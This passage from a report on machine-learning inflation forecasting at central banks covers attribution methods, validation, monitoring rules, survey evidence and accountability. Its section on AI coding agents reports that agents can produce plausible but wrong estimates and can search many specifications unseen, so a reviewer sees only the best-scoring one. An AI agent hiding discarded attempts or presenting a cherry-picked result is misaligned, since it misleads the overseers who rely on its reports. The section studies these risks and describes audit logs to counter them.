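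A model normally cannot produce the forecast from "wages alone" in the example, because its software needs a value for every predictor. Someone has to decide what value to use in place of expectations.

Joseph fills the gap with values from a background dataset, such as the training data, and averages the resulting forecasts:

f(S) = (1/B) Σ_b f(current values for S, values from month b for the rest)

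Here B is the number of months in the background data. The formula treats the predictors as independent, so the model may have to forecast from combinations that have never occurred, such as very high wage growth with the low inflation expectations of 2020.

The alternative is to fill in values that are likely given the predictors in the set. If wage growth is high, expectations are probably high too, so the forecast from wages alone will be closer to the full forecast. In the example, it might be 3.0% instead of 2.6%, and the forecast from expectations alone might be 2.9% instead of 2.3%. Wages would then contribute 0.65 points and expectations 0.55, although neither the model nor the data has changed. This method can even attribute part of the forecast to a series the model never uses, if that series is correlated with one it does use.

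The choice of background period can determine whether a variable appears to raise or lower the inflation forecast. Suppose each point of wage growth adds 0.5 points to the forecast, and wage growth is now 4%. Compared with a long-run average of 2%, wages contribute +1 point. Compared with the last two years, when they grew by 5% on average, they contribute −0.5 points. Both figures are correct. Joseph therefore asks researchers to be open and consistent about the background they use. For a central bank, this means printing the background period on every chart and showing both versions if the period changes between meetings.

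### Testing the contributions

A model can give a predictor a large contribution that has nothing to do with later inflation. Joseph's Shapley regression tests for this by regressing the outcomes on the contributions:

yᵢ = φ₀ + β₁φ₁ᵢ + … + βₙφₙᵢ + εᵢ

Here yᵢ is actual inflation, φ₀ is the average forecast and φₖᵢ is the contribution of predictor k to forecast i. A predictor's β is 1 if the model has learned its effect perfectly and close to 0 if its contributions are noise. The test is whether the data reject the hypothesis that β is zero or negative.

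Suppose wages have a β of 0.9 with a standard error of 0.3, and shipping costs have a β of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.4. Staff then have good reason to mention wages to the committee but little reason to mention shipping costs. A precisely estimated β of 0.5 would mean that the contributions were informative but typically twice as large as they should have been.

The coefficients do not show how important a predictor is. Joseph measures importance by the predictor's average share of the absolute contributions. In the earlier example, the share for wages is 0.75/1.2, or 63%. Pratap and colleagues apply the same framework to their Phillips curve for India.

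The test is valid only on data that the model was not trained on, and the test sample can't be too large relative to the training sample. If the model's error shrinks in proportion to m^(−ξ), where m is the number of training observations, the test sample can have roughly m^(2ξ) observations at most. With 240 months of training data, that allows about 80 test months if ξ is 0.4, but only 15 if ξ is 0.25. ξ is usually unknown, so Joseph estimates it by refitting the model on samples of different sizes.

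Rotating randomly chosen parts of the sample between training and testing uses all the data, but this method is designed mainly for independent observations. With overlapping inflation rates, it would leak information between neighbouring months. A central bank should instead save the contributions at every date in its backtest and use those, with standard errors that allow for the overlap.

Staff can also apply the refitting check for the components of an economic equation to Shapley values, and can extend it by leaving out one year of data at a time. If wages contribute between 0.6 and 0.8 points in nearly every version, staff can report that range to the committee. If the range is −0.2 to 0.9, they should not name wages as a reason for the forecast. They should also try another kind of model, because the two versions of Montes-Galdón's trend model gave different main drivers.

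Passing these tests still does not establish a cause. Umbrella sales could have a stable, significant contribution to a forecast of rain.

### Which data made the forecast more accurate

A predictor can change a forecast a lot and make it less accurate. To find out which data improved accuracy, staff can apply the Shapley formula to the reduction in forecast error instead of to the forecast.

Suppose a benchmark has an average error of 0.50 points. Adding data on typical price changes lowers it to 0.46, adding data on extreme price changes lowers it to 0.48, and adding both lowers it to 0.42. The data on typical changes reduce the error by 0.04 if added first and 0.06 if added second, so their contribution is the average, 0.05. The same calculation gives 0.03 for the data on extreme changes.

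Chen and colleagues made this kind of calculation for their forecasts of UK inflation based on individual price quotes. After 2020, the gains came from the centre and tails of the distribution of price changes and from dummy variables for the month of the year. The share of prices that changed contributed almost nothing.

The dummies contain no information about individual prices, so part of the gain that Chen and colleagues attribute to the price data reflects seasonal patterns. Their result for the share of changed prices is also hard to reconcile with Bobeica and colleagues' explanation for the threshold in selling price expectations. If the frequency of price changes is informative when inflation is high, it should have helped forecast UK inflation after 2020. Both findings could still be right, since firms' plans may be informative when past price changes are not.

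This method needs actual outcomes, so it can't explain today's forecast. It is more useful for deciding which datasets to keep paying for.

### Weights on past episodes

Economists often explain a forecast by comparing the present with the past. Goulet Coulombe, Göbel and Klieber show that the forecasts of many models can be written this way, as a weighted sum of past outcomes:

ŷ = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + w_N y_N

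For a random forest, these are the same weights that produce the ECB's band. For ridge regression, they are

w = xX′(XX′ + λI)⁻¹

where x contains the current predictors, X the past ones, and λ is the penalty. With only one past observation, no penalty and current conditions identical to the past ones, the weight is 1. If conditions are exactly opposite, it is −1. A ridge forecast can therefore rise because today looks like the reverse of a past slump, which a forest's forecast can't do because its weights are never negative.

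For a neural network with a linear final layer, the researchers run a ridge regression on the outputs of the layer before it. This reproduces the network's forecasts with over 99% accuracy. Boosted trees need a longer calculation because each tree fits the errors of the earlier ones.

Here is an invented example with two models that disagree:

| Episode | Average inflation, % | Weight in model A | Contribution | Weight in model B | Contribution |
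|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s surges | 9.0 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Calm decades | 2.2 | 0.70 | 1.54 | 0.90 | 1.98 |
| 2008–2009 slump | −1.0 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Forecast, % | | | 3.74 | | 2.38 |

The committee can now debate whether the present resembles the 1970s, which requires no knowledge of machine learning.

*Explaining machine learning based forecasts through historical analogies*, by Goulet Coulombe, Klieber and Göbel, compares US inflation forecasts from boosted trees and Goulet Coulombe's neural Phillips curve. In early 2021, the trees put most weight on the previous 30 years of low inflation and forecast a rate slightly above 2%. The neural Phillips curve gave increasing weight to the 1970s. By the second quarter of 2022, when inflation peaked, both models relied heavily on the 1970s.

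Economists can also use the weights to spot a poor comparison with the past. For the third quarter of 2020, every model in the 2024 paper forecast inflation below the actual 4.5%, and some forecast as low as −5%. The models had put disproportionate weight on the financial crisis, especially late 2008, when oil prices also collapsed. An economist who saw this could have argued that a lockdown was a different kind of shock.

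But a forecast can be inaccurate even when its comparison with the past is convincing. In slides of the same title, Goulet Coulombe, Göbel and Klieber (2026) report each model's RMSE as a ratio to that of an autoregression with four lags. From 2021 to early 2024, the ratio was 0.90 for the neural Phillips curve and 0.99 for the boosted trees. When 2020 is included, the ratios are 1.36 and 0.80, so the model with the better account of 2021 had much larger errors overall. In mid-2021, nobody could have known from the weights alone which model to believe. The method also produced a persuasive false alarm in 2022, when several models predicted a significant US contraction because they emphasized earlier periods of rising interest rates.

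Linear models are not necessarily easier to explain in this way. In forecasts of US growth around the financial crisis, the researchers measured turnover, which is how much the weights change from one forecast to the next. It was 99.8 for a factor model and 6.8 for a neural network. The researchers haven't yet developed confidence bands for the weights, so a committee can't tell whether a small difference in weight between two episodes is meaningful.

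For a hybrid system, it helps to know which part of the model a comparison with the past comes from. *LGB+* (2026) splits the weights on past periods between a linear part and boosted trees. In its forecast of US unemployment near the trough of the 2007–2009 recession, the latest four quarters had the largest weight, 0.35, and most of it came from the linear part. The forecast was therefore based mainly on the fact that unemployment tends to keep rising after a rapid increase, not on a complicated pattern in the trees.

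### Changes in policy and oil prices

A variable can contribute to a forecast without causing inflation. Lenza and colleagues say that their decomposition is not causal, and their 2025 slides list the conflict between prediction and causality among the dangers of machine learning. Arce and colleagues are less careful when they write that the model can identify which factors "drive" inflation risks.

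The difference matters most for interest rates. Suppose inflation depends on demand pressure d and the interest rate i, and the central bank raises the rate when demand is strong:

π = d − 0.5i,  i = b × d

All variables are deviations from their averages. Raising the rate by one point lowers inflation by 0.5 points. But if a model has data only on inflation and interest rates, it will learn the relationship that results from combining the two equations:

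π = (1/b − 0.5) × i

If b is 1, the model predicts that inflation will be 0.5 points higher when the interest rate is one point higher. This forecast is good as long as the bank behaves as before, because high rates are a sign of strong demand. But a policymaker who took it as advice would cut rates to lower inflation, and the cut would raise inflation instead. If the bank starts to respond twice as strongly, so that b is 2, the interest rate no longer predicts inflation, although a rate rise still has the same effect.

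Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relationships estimated under one policy may break down under another, because households and firms adapt to the new policy. Economists call this the Lucas critique. If firms expect a tougher central bank, they may raise prices less in the first place, so even the −0.5 in the example could change. More data or a more flexible algorithm does not solve this problem when all the data come from the old policy.

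If staff entered a 20% higher oil price into the ECB's forest and changed nothing else, the forecast might barely move. The forest gets much of the same information from expectations and producer prices, which would still have their old values. A real oil shock would change those too, and its effect would also depend on whether the price rose because of a supply cut or a booming world economy.

Central banks therefore leave such questions to structural models. The answers are only as reliable as the models' assumptions about how people and firms respond, but the committee can examine those assumptions. At the ECB, Arce and colleagues describe the analysis of oil price surprises as separate from the forest. ECB slides with data up to March 2025 update charts from a speech that used macroeconomic models to study the policy response to the 2021–2022 surge. According to FXStreet's *ECB's Lane*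 (2025), Lane said in June 2025 that the bank should examine how alternative interest rate paths perform in different scenarios.

The structural and statistical models will usually disagree about the baseline, so staff have to reconcile them. One way is to start the structural model from the statistical forecast. The ECB does this by imposing its near-term inflation path on its main model, and Norges Bank does it by feeding the adjusted SMART forecast into NEMO.

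Staff can also take only the effect of the scenario from the structural model. Suppose the hybrid system forecasts inflation of 2.6%. The structural model forecasts 2.4% with the assumed oil price and 2.9% with a higher one. Staff add the difference of 0.5 percentage points to the hybrid forecast and present 3.1% as the scenario. This assumes that the effect of oil does not depend on the starting point, which is doubtful for large shocks. A non-linear structural model, such as the one in *Beware of large shocks!*, would suit those better.

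### Whether explanations improve decisions

Arce and colleagues write that the forest "made a tangible difference" after the pandemic. Their testimony is useful because they work with the model, but they also helped to build it, and they do not compare decisions made with and without its explanations. The 2021 example from Goulet Coulombe and colleagues shows what an analyst could have seen, but it does not establish what anyone would have decided.

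A clear explanation could make staff more confident in a bad forecast. A bank could test this by giving its own economists forecasts for past dates, with the dates removed and explanations attached to a randomly chosen half. Some of the forecasts should come from a model with a deliberate fault. If the explanations help, economists who see them should correct the faulty forecasts more often and leave the good ones alone.

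## Approving, running and monitoring the system

Before a model influences interest rates, people who did not build it should be able to reproduce its forecasts, and staff need to know what to do if it fails.

### From research model to policy input

The process starts with a written purpose. For the ECB's forest it might read "forecast core inflation three and six months ahead, as a cross-check on the staff projection". This wording excludes the twelve-month horizon, where a random walk was more accurate, and any question about the effect of raising rates. It also determines which forecast errors the model will later be judged on. A central bank's model can have a narrow purpose. The ECB's *Central banking models in times of uncertainty* (2026) explains that the bank maintains a suite of models for complementary purposes and does not aspire to one that includes everything.

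The second step is independent replication. An economist from outside the development team first reruns the original code on the saved data, which should give the same forecasts to the last decimal. Then the economist rebuilds the model from its written description alone. This takes more work but finds more problems, because any difference in the forecasts points to a choice that nobody wrote down. Random forests and neural networks depend on random numbers, so the team first has to measure how much the forecasts vary between runs. If ten runs with different random numbers give forecasts between 2.38% and 2.44%, a rebuilt model that forecasts 2.55% uses different data or code.

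Replication fails more often than most developers expect. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) had a language model rerun 4,452 replication packages from five economics journals. The workflow flagged discrepancies with the published findings in 3,460 (78%) of the articles or their appendices. Many may be trivial, such as a rounding difference in an appendix. But researchers had prepared these packages for strangers to use, and a central bank's internal code rarely gets that much care.

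In the third step, the model forecasts live but has no influence on policy. Staff save every forecast with a time stamp, and the economists who prepare the projection do not see it. A two-year trial yields only twelve scored forecasts at the twelve-month horizon, because those from the second year have no outcomes yet. The trial therefore mainly tests operations. Staff learn whether the data arrive in time and how much the forecast jumps between rounds for no reason they can explain.

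The trial also lets staff check the backtest. After the trial, they run the backtest code for the same dates and compare its forecasts with those the model issued. The two sets should be identical. If the backtest's forecasts are more accurate, look-ahead leakage is the likely cause.

Approval should come from someone who neither built the model nor depends on its success. It should state the model's purpose, its forecast horizons, a limit on its influence and the date when approval lapses. The limit can be a maximum weight in the combined forecast. If that weight is 0.2, a machine-learning forecast 0.6 percentage points above the BVAR's raises the combined forecast by at most 0.12 points. *Governance of AI adoption in central banks* proposes ten institution-wide actions, including an interdisciplinary committee, an inventory of AI tools, detailed risk assessments, regular monitoring and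 incident reports. The inventory is the easiest to neglect, and it should include even a random forest that one economist runs on a laptop before each meeting.

Version control lets staff reproduce any past forecast exactly. They need the data, settings and code saved with each forecast, plus the random seed and the versions of the software libraries. With a foundation model, they also keep their own copy of its parameters, because the developer may replace the file. Re-estimating the model on a new month of data doesn't create a new version, but adding a predictor or changing the leaf size does. The new version starts its own live record, and the old one keeps running beside it for a while, so that nobody can hide a bad record by changing the model.

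### Late data and failed runs

Statistical offices sometimes miss a release. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics did not publish an overall consumer price index for October 2025 because a government shutdown had stopped price collection. A model that uses the last twelve monthly price changes as inputs then has a gap for a year. If staff decide how to fill it on the morning of a deadline, they may choose differently from month to month, or choose whatever gives a comfortable forecast. The bank should write the rule beforehand, for example that staff fill a single missing value with the previous one and switch to the fallback if more than five series are missing.

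The right fallback depends on how the bank has joined the models:

| Design | Fallback |
|---|---|
| Separate cross-check | Show the committee no forecast from the model, and say why |
| Residual correction | Set the correction to zero, which leaves the BVAR's forecast |
| Weighted average | Give the failed model's weight to the others |
| Learned function in an equation | Switch to a linear version of the same equation |

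The last design is the most awkward because its equation can't produce a forecast if one of its terms is missing, so staff have to keep the linear version estimated and ready. In every design, they should deliberately use the fallback once or twice a year, because code that nobody has run for a long time will probably not work when they need it.

### A rule for monitoring

Central banks do watch their errors. According to Central Banking's *Economics 2024* (2024), a benchmarking survey by the trade publication, they widely use forecast errors to make key model adjustments. Deciding after the errors have arrived which ones matter is risky, however, because developers can nearly always find a reason to excuse a bad year. Here is a rule that a bank could adopt in advance for a quarterly forecast three months ahead:

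1. Before the outcome is known, log the system's forecast, its 68% band, the benchmark's forecast and the version number.
2. When the agreed data release comes out, calculate both errors.
3. Divide the system's RMSE over the last eight forecasts by the benchmark's.
4. Open a review if the ratio is above 1.25, or if at least five of the eight outcomes were outside the band.

The benchmark stays fixed, for example as an autoregression with the same number of lags throughout. If staff could replace it, they might pick one that had recently done badly, which would make the system look better by comparison.

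In this invented example, each error is the outcome minus the forecast, in percentage points.

| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System's error | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Benchmark's error | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Ratio over eight quarters | | | | | | | | 1.20 | 1.30 |

The ratio passes 1.25 in the ninth quarter and a review begins. The reviewers first look for mistakes in the data and code, which are the easiest explanation to check. Then they look at the signs of the forecast errors. The last six are all positive, so the system has been forecasting too low for a year and a half. The benchmark has also been forecasting too low, which suggests that something unusual has happened to inflation and that the system is forecasting it less accurately than the benchmark.

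Under this rule, if the system and the benchmark are equally accurate, the ratio of their RMSEs will still exceed 1.25 by chance in 9% of checks. This assumes normal errors that are independent from quarter to quarter and have a correlation of 0.9 between the models. With a correlation of only 0.5, the false alarm rate rises to 24%. Even at 9%, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years is 38% or more. If the system's true RMSE is 1.25 times the benchmark's, a single check has only an even chance of detecting this. The trigger for the band gives a false alarm in 7.5% of checks on a calibrated model.

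With so little data, no threshold does much better. A bank that raises it to avoid false alarms will miss more real failures. The trigger should therefore start a review rather than switch the model off automatically, and the review needs a deadline, such as the next forecasting round.

Staff can detect some problems before outcomes are known. They can count how many predictors are outside the range of the training data, where a tree-based model stops responding to further changes in them. Each month, they can also rerun the model on the previous month's data and check that the forecast is the same. If it differs, either someone changed the code or a software update changed the result.

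### What twelve forecasts are worth

A bank that forecasts annual inflation every month collects twelve errors a year, but they are not independent because the forecast periods overlap. If prices jump unexpectedly in March, all twelve forecasts made from the previous March through February miss the jump, so a single shock affects all twelve errors.

The size of this effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let the error of a twelve-month forecast be the sum of twelve independent monthly surprises. Two forecasts made k months apart share 12 − k of those surprises, so the correlation of their errors is

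ρₖ = 1 − k/12

If the surprises follow a normal distribution, the correlation of the squared errors is ρₖ². The average of n squared errors is then as precise as the average from this many independent forecasts:

n* = n² / [n + 2 Σₖ (n − k)ρₖ²]

The sum runs over k from 1 to 11. For n = 12, it gives 144/72.5, or about 2. The table shows the result for longer records and, using the matching formula, for forecasts three months ahead.

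| Monthly forecasts scored | 12 | 24 | 60 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth, 12 months ahead | 2.0 | 3.4 | 7.9 | 15.3 |
| Worth, 3 months ahead | 6.0 | 11.7 | 28.7 | 57.1 |

A year of scored twelve-month forecasts therefore provides about as much evidence on accuracy as two independent tests, and only as much as 1.5 tests on whether the forecasts are too high or too low on average. Both numbers are likely to be lower in practice because surprises tend to be related from month to month. An energy shock, for example, takes time to spread through the economy.

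Monitoring has to rely mostly on short-horizon forecasts, even at a bank that cares most about long horizons. But accurate three-month forecasts don't prove that the twelve-month forecast is sound, so for the system's first decade the bank relies largely on its backtest to judge the twelve-month forecast.

### The Bernanke review

The Bank of England had not properly maintained its forecasting system. After the inflation surge, it asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. His April 2024 report called for major changes to infrastructure, core models, staffing and communications, according to Central Banking's *Economic modelling* page.

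Bernanke found that some of the Bank's key software was out of date, that its central model had significant shortcomings, and that years of makeshift fixes had left staff with an unwieldy system. The effect of these problems was not obvious from the forecast errors, because the Bank's forecasts had become much less accurate but so had those of other central banks and UK forecasters. The problems did limit how much analysis staff could do. Staff who spend a forecasting round moving numbers between programs by hand have little time to run alternative scenarios or work out why the last forecast was wrong.

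The same can happen to a hybrid system, and probably sooner. It uses more data feeds and software libraries than a BVAR, and often only one or two people understand the machine-learning part. If they leave, the bank can still run the model but can't repair it. A bank that can't pay for maintenance should choose a simpler model, even if its forecasts are a few percent less accurate.

Since the review, the Bank has changed most visibly in how it communicates. In November 2024, its Monetary Policy Report discussed three cases for how persistent inflation might be, in line with Bernanke's advice to make more use of scenarios. A year later, the minutes began to include a short statement from each member of the rate-setting committee. Progress on software and data is much harder to judge from outside, because readers cannot tell from a published scenario how much manual work went into it.

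### Announced use and documented performance

Surveys show wide interest in AI among central banks but contain little about forecasting inflation. The Irving Fisher Committee, a forum of central bank statisticians and economists linked to the Bank for International Settlements, returned to the subject in October 2026. Its paper *AI readiness in central banks* (Cova, 2026) attributes the growing interest to the range of activities AI could support.

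*Governance and implementation of artificial intelligence in central banks* (Araujo, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the committee's late 2024 survey, which covered 60 jurisdictions, 48% of them in Europe and 6% in Africa. Of the respondents, 88% were using generative AI, and 45% gave AI and machine learning high importance in their strategic planning. Almost half intended to spend at least 5% of their budget on such projects within three years, but most projects were still pilots. Respondents expected the largest effects in cyber security, statistics and research, and milder ones in monetary policy.

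Generative AI had spread fastest for writing text and code, so the 88% doesn't show how many banks forecast with machine learning. For example, Euronews' *How AI is forcing central banks to rethink inflation and rates* (2026) lists text assistants, document analysis and a model that evaluates central bank communications at the Bundesbank, but no forecasting models.

Central Banking's *Central banks complement traditional models with AI* (2026) covers a survey of 31 central banks. Most of their economics departments now add machine learning or AI to their traditional tools, but they still usually forecast with time-series and semi-structural models. In the *Economics Benchmarks 2026 report* from the same survey, respondents rated AI's impact on their work an average of three out of five, nearly 50% higher than in 2023 and 2024.

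The obstacles to running such a system are mostly ordinary. Araujo and colleagues list privacy, weak cyber security, a shortage of skills, ethical bias and the difficulty of coordinating projects run by separate departments. In a survey by SEACEN, a research and training centre for central banks in the Asia-Pacific region, 95% of institutions cited information security as a key risk, 84% cited dependence on outside suppliers and 79% cited the opacity of models. SEACEN also found that outdated IT systems and data held in separate departments hinder projects. A forest model for inflation trained on public statistics avoids most of the privacy problem, and a bank can run it without an outside supplier, which leaves opacity and staffing as the remaining obstacles.

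In August 2026, the Bank of Ghana joined the central banks that say they use these tools to forecast inflation. The Business & Financial Times' *BoG targets faster policy response* (2026) reports that the bank is using AI and machine learning to strengthen its inflation and growth forecasts, so that policymakers can spot changes in the economy and respond sooner. The article shows that the tools are in use, but to judge how well they forecast, an outsider would need to know the type of model, the date of the first live forecast, and how the errors since then compare with those of a benchmark.

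The choice of benchmark would matter a lot in Ghana, where inflation passed 50% in late 2022 and later fell to single digits. A random walk overshoots throughout such a decline, so almost any model that forecasts falling inflation will beat it.

The ECB is further along because it has published a backtest and a short record of live forecasts. Most central bank announcements include neither.

### Agents that do the econometrics

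AI agents, which are language models that write, run and revise code, may soon do some of the work described in this section. The Bank for International Settlements published a framework for this in November 2026. *MaRCo@BIS* (Perez-Cruz, 2026) describes it as a "MAcroeconometric Research Companion" in which an ordinary coding agent reads plain-text workflow files, a verified dictionary of standard model specifications, and a tested reference library.

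An economist who asks a language-model agent for "a BVAR with a standard prior" could get any of several models, depending on what the agent learned in training. With the dictionary, the agent can look up the exact specification, and a reviewer can check that one definition instead of new code every time. But "verified" and "tested" apply only to the dictionary's entries, and an agent can still estimate a correct specification on the wrong data.

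*Agentic Workflows for Economic Research* (2025) goes further and uses a fixed procedure instead of a language model to convert each equation into code. Automatic checks then confirm, for example, that no parameter is missing and that the program includes every equation.

Galiani, López and Sosa (2026), in *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, tested language models on 40 tasks in three statistical languages. Two recent models succeeded 79% of the time when they only wrote the script, and 97% of the time when they could also run and revise it. But a forecasting round has many steps, so even a low error rate adds up. If a round takes 20 tasks and each succeeds independently 97% of the time, the whole round is free of errors only 54% of the time.

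Galiani and colleagues found that running the code removes most failures but only some of the wrong estimates. The wrong estimates that remain are harder to notice than a crash, because the script finishes normally. For example, an agent that has to report year-on-year inflation might annualise the latest monthly change instead. If prices rose 0.3% that month, it would report 3.7%, which looks plausible even if the right answer is 2.5%.

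Agents have become much better at checking each other's work. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested automated checkers on policy evaluation papers with one error each. The share of errors detected rose from around 30% with the first reasoning models to 99% with the best model in July 2026. A bank should run such a checker on every model it approves. The bank still needs people to check facts that are not in the code or text, such as whether a series had been published by the forecast date, or whether the committee wanted headline or core inflation.

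A reviewer also has to know what the agent tried and discarded. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, warns that coding agents make it quick and easy to search through specifications, which gives researchers more hidden choices. In the earlier example with 80 forecasts, the luckiest of 20 models that were no better than the benchmark had an average RMSE ratio of 0.94. An agent can try 1,000 such models overnight, and the best would have a ratio of about 0.88 if their results were independent. Variants of one model are far from independent, so the actual ratio would be higher, but a reviewer who sees only the best model cannot correct for the search.

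Shin's case study is about combining forecasts, so a bank could copy the approach quite directly. The economist fixes the data, the test dates and the scoring rule, and lets the agent change only the script that contains the model. The log stores every script with its score. Then someone scores the best-scoring script once, on dates the agent has never had access to.

### Who answers for the decision

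The committee that sets interest rates is legally responsible for its decisions. If it raises rates because of a forecast that turns out to be wrong, its members have to defend the decision before parliament, even if a machine-learning model produced the forecast.

Critics think this answer comes too late in the process. In *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?*, Mustacchi (2026) argues that a model can shape a decision without making it, by influencing which risks the committee considers. Keeping a human in the loop does not solve this unless the people involved can understand the model's output, question it and reject it. Otherwise, responsibility is clear on paper but in practice is spread across models, technical teams and policymakers. She wants banks to be able to reconstruct what the system produced, who reviewed it, which limitations they found, whether anyone overrode it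 and who took responsibility for using it.

Central banks reply that people make the decisions, with models to inform them. The ECB has stressed that humans must stay firmly in control, as Mustacchi herself notes. According to NDTV's *World's Central Banks Are Wary Of AI, Struggling To Quit The Dollar*, a participant in a working group of ten central banks said, "AI helps us see more, but decisions must remain with people". That group was discussing reserve management, but central bankers say much the same about interest rates.

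The case for using machine-learning models that committee members cannot inspect is stronger than critics usually allow. Members have relied for decades on models that few of them could inspect. Hardly any could find a coding error in a DSGE model, and staff judgement is not transparent either. Logged forecasts from a random forest are easier to audit than an economist's decision to add 0.2 percentage points because the forecast seemed too low.

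But the reply doesn't answer Mustacchi's demand for a record. Publishing the code, forecasts and errors supplies only part of it. Outsiders could then score the model, and rerun it if the data are public, but they still couldn't tell whether it changed the decision. Suppose the model forecast 3.1%, and staff raised their projection from 2.7% to 2.8%. Outsiders wouldn't know whether staff raised it because of the model or because of a wage figure that came out the same day.

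Only the bank can record how the learned model changed its forecast, and it has to do so at the time. If the model is part of a weighted average, staff can recalculate the forecast without it and store both numbers. If the model is a separate cross-check, staff can save their own projection before seeing the model's, then write a signed note of what they changed and why. Mustacchi does not ask banks to publish every technical output, and some delay is reasonable because a fresh forecast could move markets. A bank that waits can still prove that it hasn't altered the file by publishing a digital fingerprint on the day of the forecast, a short code calculated from the file's contents, and releasing the file itself a year later. Anyone can then recalculate the code and check that it matches.

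Such a record would also show whether staff are actually checking the model's forecasts. If they have accepted the forecast in forty consecutive rounds, either the model is remarkably good or nobody is checking it. If they have overridden it, the bank can compare the errors with and without their changes to find out whether its economists are improving the forecast.
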